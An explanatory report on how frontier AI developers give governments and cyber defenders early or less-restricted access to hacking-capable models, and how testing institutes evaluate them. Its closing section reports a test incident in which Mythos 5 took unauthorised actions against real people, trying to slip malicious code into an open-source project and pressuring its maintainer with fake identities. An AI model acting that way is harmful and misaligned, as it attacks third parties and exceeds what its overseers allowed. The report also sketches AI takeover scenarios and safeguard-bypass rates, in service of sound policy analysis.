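# Early access to frontier AI models for governments and cyber defenders

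## What is early access, and what is it meant to balance?

Early access means that a developer lets selected outsiders use a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before the public can, or instead of releasing it publicly. These outsiders are mostly security agencies, government institutes that test AI, and teams that protect widely used software. The practice became prominent on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

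Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* put the number of partners at about 50. Many of the launch partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that Anthropic's own staff had used it widely during the later stages of its development. The public got a model of the same class later. On 9 June, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, reported that Anthropic was releasing that model, Fable 5, to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview.

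### Many AIs, or one that is far ahead

Some people expect AI systems to keep one another in check. If many people and organisations hold systems of similar strength, no single system or owner can easily overpower the rest, and defenders with AI can hold off attackers with AI. The idea goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) recounts the founders' reasoning that a large collection of independent AIs would stop the bad ones, just as people work together to stop criminals. In an interview reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open*, Sam Altman said he wanted AI to be free for all to use, and did not want one owner to end up "a million times more powerful than any human". Altman's *Our principles* (2026) still presents a choice between power held by a few companies and power spread among people.

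Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that computer security will eventually favour defence. He reasons that once very good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers will run it on their own code before release, and an attacker who runs the same tool afterwards will find little left. He grants that if only the attacker had a superb bug finder, it would find plenty in the short term. His whole case depends on other actors at least roughly keeping up with the leader, and he considers defence unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else does.

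Unreleased models, which a developer can use but the public cannot, put that condition in doubt. The public and most defenders may be facing a model stronger than any they can use, and they may not know it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used several later models internally before release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and was still months from release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) uses this example to argue that the strongest systems are increasingly hidden from the public.

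How much Mythos changed is disputed. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power shift*, argues that after ChatGPT launched, anyone with a few dollars could use the best model in existence, and that this has ended for good. Several commenters replied that the companies had always had better models than the ones they sold. The evidence about GPT-4 supports the commenters' account of the past. But in April 2026 Anthropic did more than delay a launch. It said it did not plan a general release of a finished model, because of what the model could do, and it chose which organisations could have it. There are also commercial reasons to expect companies to withhold more models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to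 keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but one interviewee described a plausible mechanism, in which a company trains a large model, uses it to train cheaper ones, and sells only those.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) records a disagreement about how large a lead one AI can have before others can't defend against it. The discussion covers Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company loses control of its AI and the AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, fears that well-behaved AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, because the stronger system would think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson, another participant, thinks six months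 is tolerable, since an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to roll out. Neither figure applies to attacks on software flaws, which need no factories. Abram Demski raised the separate concern that if hundreds of companies train AI with similar methods on similar data, their systems may fail in similar ways, so having many AIs doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

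### Three gaps

Early access gives some trusted outsiders the strongest model before the public can have it. It is one response to the problem of unreleased models. In August 2025, eight months before Mythos, Delaney and Acharya proposed that the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms find and patch flaws before attackers can use public models to exploit them. Whether this is an adequate response depends on which imbalance one is worried about, and discussions of early access often conflate three.

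One is the gap between what a developer's own staff can do with its best model and what everyone else can do with the best model on sale. Part of the gap is time, because staff can use a new model before the public can. The company could also run a model internally with fewer safety constraints than it imposes on customers, a possibility that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises while conceding that outsiders have little way of knowing. The company also knows more about the model than the public does. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier, 2026) compares Anthropic's evidence for its decision to a highlight reel. Anthropic reported 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, against two for its previous flagship model, but did not report how often Mythos wrongly flagged sound code. The gap can also grow, because a company that uses its best model for AI research is shaping the next models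 too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of public release for this reason.

Early access does little to close this gap. When a bank scans its code with Mythos Preview, its customers get a safer bank but can't use the model themselves. A testing institute that publishes its results can tell the public something about what a company has, but doesn't let them use it. Closing the gap requires releasing the model.

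The gap between attackers and defenders is a separate issue, in which the AI company is mainly a supplier. The attackers are criminals and hostile states, who will sooner or later get equivalent capabilities from a later public model, from an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), or by theft. Anthropic expected capabilities like those of Mythos to spread before long. The most important recipients are security teams, especially at large software companies, because one fix at the source protects every user who installs it. The outcome is still uncertain because attackers can use the same skill to find flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as an open question whether work on defensive AI brings a net gain in security or speeds up offence.

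The remaining gap is between the company and the government. A government cannot sensibly regulate a model it knows nothing about, or prepare for its effects. Testing institutes can narrow this gap by measuring what a model can do. The main ones are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI have also let both institutes attack non-public versions of the filters that guard their models, and used the weaknesses found to strengthen those filters. But measuring a model's hacking ability does not fix vulnerable software in places such as hospitals. Early access lets security agencies use the model as well as learn about it, so they can protect government networks with it. Some of these agencies also break into other countries' networks, so giving them a stronger model narrows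 the gap between their government and the company but also equips another attacker against foreign defenders.

So a country could have a well-informed testing institute but badly defended hospitals, or the reverse. Even with a well-informed institute and well-defended hospitals, its citizens could still be far behind the companies.

### How a flaw becomes an attack, or a patch

The gap between attackers and defenders depends on a sequence of steps. Suppose that thousands of clinics take bookings with the same small program. It sets aside room for 100 characters of a patient's name, but its programmers forgot to make it check the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program stores what to do next. The missing check is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use. Ten years may pass before a person or an AI model notices it.

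Finding a software flaw does no damage by itself. To use the flaw, someone has to develop an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it, such as a string of characters that makes a clinic's server release its records. Attackers write exploits to break into systems, while defenders write them to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing urgently.

The program's maintainers then add the length check and publish a corrected version, the patch. The patch protects a clinic only once the clinic installs it, and a clinic that cannot stop taking bookings on a working day may need weeks to do so. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one, spot the added check and work backwards to the flaw. The interval between a patch's release and its installation is called the "patch gap". *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), written for Google's bug-hunting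 team, Project Zero, says AI has made working backwards from a patch so fast that zero is now a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of the time from patch to exploit.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them a fixed time before publishing the details. Secrecy gives the maintainers a chance to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline keeps them from delaying the fix indefinitely. By long-standing convention, the finder publishes 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If a researcher found the clinic flaw on 1 March and the maintainers patched it on 21 March, the details would come out around 5 May. Without a patch, they would come out on 30 May.

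For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are public, anyone can recompute it and confirm that they match what Anthropic recorded earlier. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists more than 7,000 hashes.

The 90-day convention is giving way to shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the convention assumed that repairs moved at human speed and that a second person was unlikely to find the same bug in the meantime. AI has undermined both assumptions. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not, and will wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before giving full technical details. Where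 attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days. Project Zero is moving more gradually, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, after software vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The two organisations disagree about whether secrecy still helps once a patch is out. Anthropic keeps a waiting period so that users can install the fix. Project Zero has abolished its own because Silvanovich thinks such a period can endanger users by giving the false impression that a bug's details are still secret.

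A strong model helps whoever has it find software vulnerabilities and write exploits faster. It can also help write patches, but it helps much less with installing them, which a clinic, for example, may have to put off until a quiet evening. Much of the benefit of early access for defenders is therefore more time for slower steps like installation.

### Before 2024

Companies had held back models before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only its smallest version, citing the risk that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, though he says the experience taught OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from each release. Sceptics of Mythos have pointed to GPT-2 as evidence that calling a model "too dangerous to release"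 is good advertising. GPT-2 is a weaker precedent than it looks, because OpenAI was predicting harm in 2019, whereas by the day Mythos was announced, maintainers had already patched real flaws that the model had found, one of them 27 years old.

GPT-2's staged release still ended with OpenAI letting anyone download the files, after which it had no control over their use. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, proposed "structured access" as an alternative, in which the developer keeps the files and lets people use the model through an interface where it can set limits, watch for misuse and cut users off. Early access in 2026 mostly works this way. Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

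Governments became involved a year after Shevlane's proposal. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed that governments should take part in such testing, and Britain set up the institute that is now AISI. The promises were voluntary and did not specify who would test what, or when. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first formal testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024.

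## How do AI companies choose which defenders get stronger models?

A framework published in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, describes three ways developers can decide who gets AI models that are good at hacking. The framework covers differential access, the policy of giving defenders stronger AI capabilities than others have, or giving them sooner. Under Promote Access, a developer spreads the model widely, sometimes by letting anyone download it, and helps defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are and controls what each may do. Under Deny by Default, the developer gives access only to a few defenders it has vetted closely. Under the framework, the more dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands, the closer the developer should come to Deny by Default.

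Developers should also consider the defender's maturity, meaning how well it can use a powerful model securely, and its importance to other people's security. A more mature defender can have a stronger model. When access is scarce, a company that supplies software or security services to many others should come before one that protects only itself. The framework is partly a criticism of developers, who at the time asked how criminals might misuse a capability but seldom asked whether defenders could safely adopt it. Withholding a capability from everyone can leave defenders worse off, because attackers may get it anyway.

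Suppose a rural hospital and the maker of a popular web browser ask for the same model. Both are important, but the hospital has two IT staff and the browser maker has a large security team. If the model is no better at hacking than models anyone can download, the developer should give it to both. Its main task is then to get the hospital to use the model, perhaps by covering the cost or sending someone to set it up. If the model is somewhat stronger, the developer should check who both applicants are and give them different permissions. The browser maker could have it write exploits to prove that flaws are real, while the hospital could have it explain suspicious files and rank known flaws by urgency.

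If the model can break into systems as well as a state's hackers can, only the browser maker should get it. If the hospital had it too, criminals who stole the hospital's login could use it, and the hospital couldn't fix most of the flaws the model found. The hospital would still benefit from a safer browser. The framework also proposes that a government or developer that keeps such a model to itself run mock attacks on the hospital's network and send it a list of weaknesses. The framework lists considerations rather than a formula, so two developers could follow it and decide differently. Anthropic's and OpenAI's initial approaches differed widely.

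### Anthropic, from a list of partners to three tiers

Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. Anthropic chose the partners itself, though open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for roughly 50 participants, an average of $2 million each. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

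On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries the first group mostly didn't cover, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how it applied this test. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also gained access.

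Anthropic kept the group small because it could not yet prevent misuse. It said it had not built safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. In the meantime, it wanted the most widely used software repaired, because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the strongest tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those.

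Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with key safeguards removed, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when a customer asks Fable 5 for something risky, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic could release Fable 5 publicly because these safeguards block "dual-use" security work, which would help an attacker as much as a defender, no matter who asks for it. A security team that bought Fable 5 would have got a model that was excellent at programming but gave little help in proving that a flaw was real.

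Users of Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models could already apply to its Cyber Verification Program to have blocked requests allowed. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an ordinary application could unblock dual-use work, such as writing exploits, but not activities with almost no legitimate use, such as developing ransomware. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked, filling in the form and getting approval for dual-use work a few days later.

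On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, divided the combined programme into three tiers, and moved Glasswing's members to the top tier. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says every tier gives access to the same models, including Mythos. A member's tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Two of the tiers are for "red teams", groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

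| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical members | Company security teams, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Security-testing firms, companies' own red teams | Teams with authority to test power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
| What it adds | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Writing exploits, running authorised mock attacks | Mock attacks on critical infrastructure, the most dangerous techniques |
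| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the hospital and the browser maker would now fill in very different applications. The hospital would probably seek Defense Access. Someone in charge of its account would show a passport or similar document, perhaps take a live selfie, and give the hospital's legal name, address and registration number. They would also describe its security work and declare that staff use a second login step besides a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let its software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second login step must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys.

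To get Red Team Access, the browser maker would also have to name its testing team and the team's leader, and prove that it has a serious security programme. It could do so with a current security certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders for bug reports for at least a year. It would have to confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance, and show its testers' qualifications, published research or a redacted report. It would also have to declare that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. If the browser maker qualified for Defense Access, Anthropic would give it that while it waited for a decision. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

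Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for some of these checks. It can see whether a customer's keys expire on time, and its console suspends access for the whole organisation if too many people have it. But organisations are asked to "attest" that they have background checks and device controls, so a careless one could be approved and still have its login stolen.

Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* how the tiers performed in Anthropic's own test, a set of multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench. The filters stopped the public version of the model at the first request every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic says it still blocks some actions at the Red Team tier, such as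 deploying ransomware or damaging physical systems. The filters still prevent most attacks of this kind at the Defense tier, which makes it less risky for Anthropic to approve people in two days. At the Red Team tier, Anthropic depends much more on choosing the right members and noticing if any of them use the model for crime.

To see what members do, Anthropic by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days and has people review requests that its automated systems flag. Customers on Google's cloud must therefore agree to share data with Anthropic, and most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can't join yet because Bedrock doesn't support human review. An organisation with an existing exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. In all tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, knocking services offline and destroying data on a large scale.

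Members may normally use the model only to protect their own systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use it for clients, who may see the finished work but may not instruct the model. Anthropic had moved in this direction on 21 August, when it began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code through a tool called Claude Security, without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when someone can talk to the model directly, and much lower when they only receive a specific product, such as a suggested patch. Claude Security comes close to the framework's idea of mock attacks as a service, and it suits organisations like the hospital, which need repairs more than access to the model.

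Cost has become less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview's. In August, the company also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, it offered free scans to open-source projects and sent engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. These measures are an example of Promote Access, applied to a model that Anthropic had refused to sell to the public six months earlier.

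### OpenAI, from verified users to a restricted model

OpenAI's programme started two months before Glasswing and initially based access on the user's identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and used automated monitors to watch for suspicious ones. The monitors also hindered legitimate work, because a request to find flaws in code can come from the code's owner or from an attacker. Individuals who verified their identity would face fewer of these obstacles, and security teams that wanted still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits, a tenth of what Anthropic later committed to Glasswing.

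On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it would expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a released model that refuses fewer requests and can reverse-engineer compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

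By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. If a user asks ordinary GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, it declines and offers to help detect vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to attack a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies with that request, writing the attack and testing it on a practice server. The model can't reliably determine who owns the website, so OpenAI has to rely on knowing who the user is.

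In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, as the starting point for most defenders. Its members could use GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system-level filters applied to other customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that OpenAI admitted those filters could block legitimate defence. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, was for people who needed to test exploits or do advanced research. It added GPT-5.6-Cyber and other models that OpenAI had trained specifically for security work.

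Some of the rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* resemble Anthropic's. In both programmes, an administrator has to switch on the extra permissions after approval. Members of Trusted Access could test only systems that they owned or had explicit permission to test. They could not extend their access to customers at all, which was stricter than Anthropic's current system of separate approvals. That rule matters a great deal for a security firm with hundreds of small clients, because many small organisations get expert help only through such firms.

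OpenAI has since become more cautious. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first only to a few approved customers, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in a software directory, a member of Daybreak Red needs further approval to use the model and pays $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Mythos 5.2. The entry also says that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that the model scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting known flaws, up from 32.1%. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set.

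The basic tier, Daybreak Blue, also offers less than it used to. Its members get the same safeguards as any other customer when they use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model on general sale. OpenAI relaxes those safeguards only for members with Daybreak Red.

Google has taken part in early access mainly through Anthropic's programme, as a partner and a seller of cloud access to Mythos. It has also built its own bug-finding agent, Big Sleep.

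### A few important institutions or many verified users

In April, Anthropic was betting that a few dozen well-chosen organisations could repair software that almost everyone depends on, while OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate and apply to small organisations as well as large ones. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them.

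Anthropic's bet is strongest for software that a large company or well-run foundation maintains centrally, such as a browser. It is weaker for problems no vendor can fix, such as a water company's badly configured network or a hospital's ten-year-old custom software. Someone has to examine each of those separately, and a programme with 200 members will not reach most of them.

OpenAI's approach reaches more of these people, but a passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do. More accounts also give thieves more chances to steal one. If criminals got hold of one approved account in a thousand each year, a programme with 200 accounts would lose one every five years on average, and a programme with 5,000 would lose five a year. The real difference in risk is smaller, because each Glasswing member has many staff who might misuse the model or lose a password. OpenAI responded by keeping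 the most permissive models for a smaller group and monitoring what verified users do. In April it warned that customers who wanted no data retention might face limits, because it would see less of how they used the model.

Each company has since moved towards the other's position. Anthropic, which started with a list of famous institutions, now takes applications from freelance bug hunters and aims to answer in two days. OpenAI, which had objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, picked the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber itself. A security firm's success now depends partly on which models it can get, and Axios calls both companies "kingmakers" in the industry.

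These changes fit the June 2025 framework better than they fit either company's stated philosophy. Each company has controlled access more tightly for the models it considered most dangerous. Anthropic widened access after it had safeguards that let it sell Fable to the public, and OpenAI restricted access when it had a model it rated Critical. A defender's chances of getting a stronger model therefore depend less on which company it approaches than on how dangerous the model is judged to be at the time. The company largely makes that judgement, although the US government has a growing say.

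### Earlier access and looser safeguards

In these programmes, "access" can mean two things. A defender may get a model before the public does, or may get a publicly available model with fewer restrictions. Companies announce both in similar language, but only earlier access narrows the gap between defenders and a company with an unreleased model.

Mythos Preview gave defenders earlier access in April, since the public could not buy an equivalent model until June, about nine weeks after the announcement. Mythos 5.2 offers a different advantage. Anthropic states that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, so vetted defenders gain permission to use abilities that are restricted in the public version. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access also offers permission rather than earlier access, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks before it described the three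 levels in May. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive but not much more capable, and OpenAI said it did not expect this version to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test.

Looser safeguards can still help defenders a great deal against outside attackers. A criminal can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, while a defender whose model refuses to confirm a flaw has to confirm it by hand. In Anthropic's results on CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5, which the company sells to everyone, completed 67.6% of the attacks with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which it reserved for vetted organisations, completed 61.7%. A defender doing this kind of work would have gained more from using Opus 5.5 without safeguards than from getting access to Mythos 5.1.

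GPT-6 Cyber gives its first customers more than a public model with the filters removed, because OpenAI trained it specially for security and the public can't use it. But it gives them less than early access to the next general-purpose model that OpenAI is testing, because they can't prepare with that model or learn much about it from a specialised one.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was opening Daybreak's two tiers days after delaying its next model, Astra, which had reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests. Daybreak's members got less restricted versions of GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept Astra, the stronger model, to itself.

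## What can government testing institutes do with a model before release?

Testing institutes often get access to models that defenders can't yet use, sometimes in versions that won't be released to customers. Daybreak's members could not use Astra in August, but AISI, the British testing institute, tested it before OpenAI released it on 3 September.

### Voluntary agreements

CAISI, the American institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to AISI, CAISI and its British counterpart had jointly tested a new model from each company by the end of that year.

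MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both of its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say which terms of the earlier agreements had changed.

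AISI works on similar terms and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. Private firms also test models, but AISI argued in 2024 that state bodies are better placed to bring national-security information into their evaluations.

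Under these agreements the developer keeps the important decisions. It can choose which version to hand over and how long before launch, and its own staff have often been using the model for some time by then. Neither institute can use its agreement to stop a release. NIST's phrase for what the testing leads to is "voluntary product improvements". (The US system of 30-day government access under Executive Order 14409 is a separate arrangement.)

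### From handover to results

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have written the exploit. The model's capability matters more for a threat estimate, because some criminals will get around the refusal or use a model without one. Testers can examine the safeguards separately by leaving them on and trying to defeat them.

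AISI runs its hacking tests on its own research systems. It puts each model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the model from the rest of AISI's network. CAISI can work in classified facilities, and specialists from other US agencies may take part.

The simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests one skill, and a real attacker has to use many skills in sequence.

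AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in vulnerabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to one part of the network, like an attacker who has already broken in. It must then complete 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

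In AISI's first round of tests, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the industrial systems.

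In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the first version AISI tested. With only ten attempts, luck could account for some of that difference, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older version had never finished, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, matched the first version of Mythos Preview by completing The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

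The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Astra's CyScenarioBench results from Irregular, a private security lab. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts overall, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranges are easier than most real targets because no defenders watch the network and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. But AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model was still making progress. A run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which a criminal group or a state could easily afford. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget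 tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that cheap evaluations can lead governments and developers to underestimate a model.

AISI also uses its simpler tests to estimate the threat from a model. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks the model can complete 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, those were tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first rate implies a nearly threefold increase over a year, and the second an almost sixfold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the suite could no longer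 measure its limit. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences.

Several groups receive the results. The developer may use them to improve its safeguards. In the US, officials from different agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, the findings inform AISI's work with "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting themselves. The public gets a summary if the institute or the developer publishes one.

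### When a test reaches real people

A model without safeguards can do damage during testing. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The models included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations unavailable to the public. Following its usual practice at the time, AISI left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

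AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm to anyone.

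The set-up was partly to blame. In several runs, faulty instructions had made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route. But the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It has since begun adding tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

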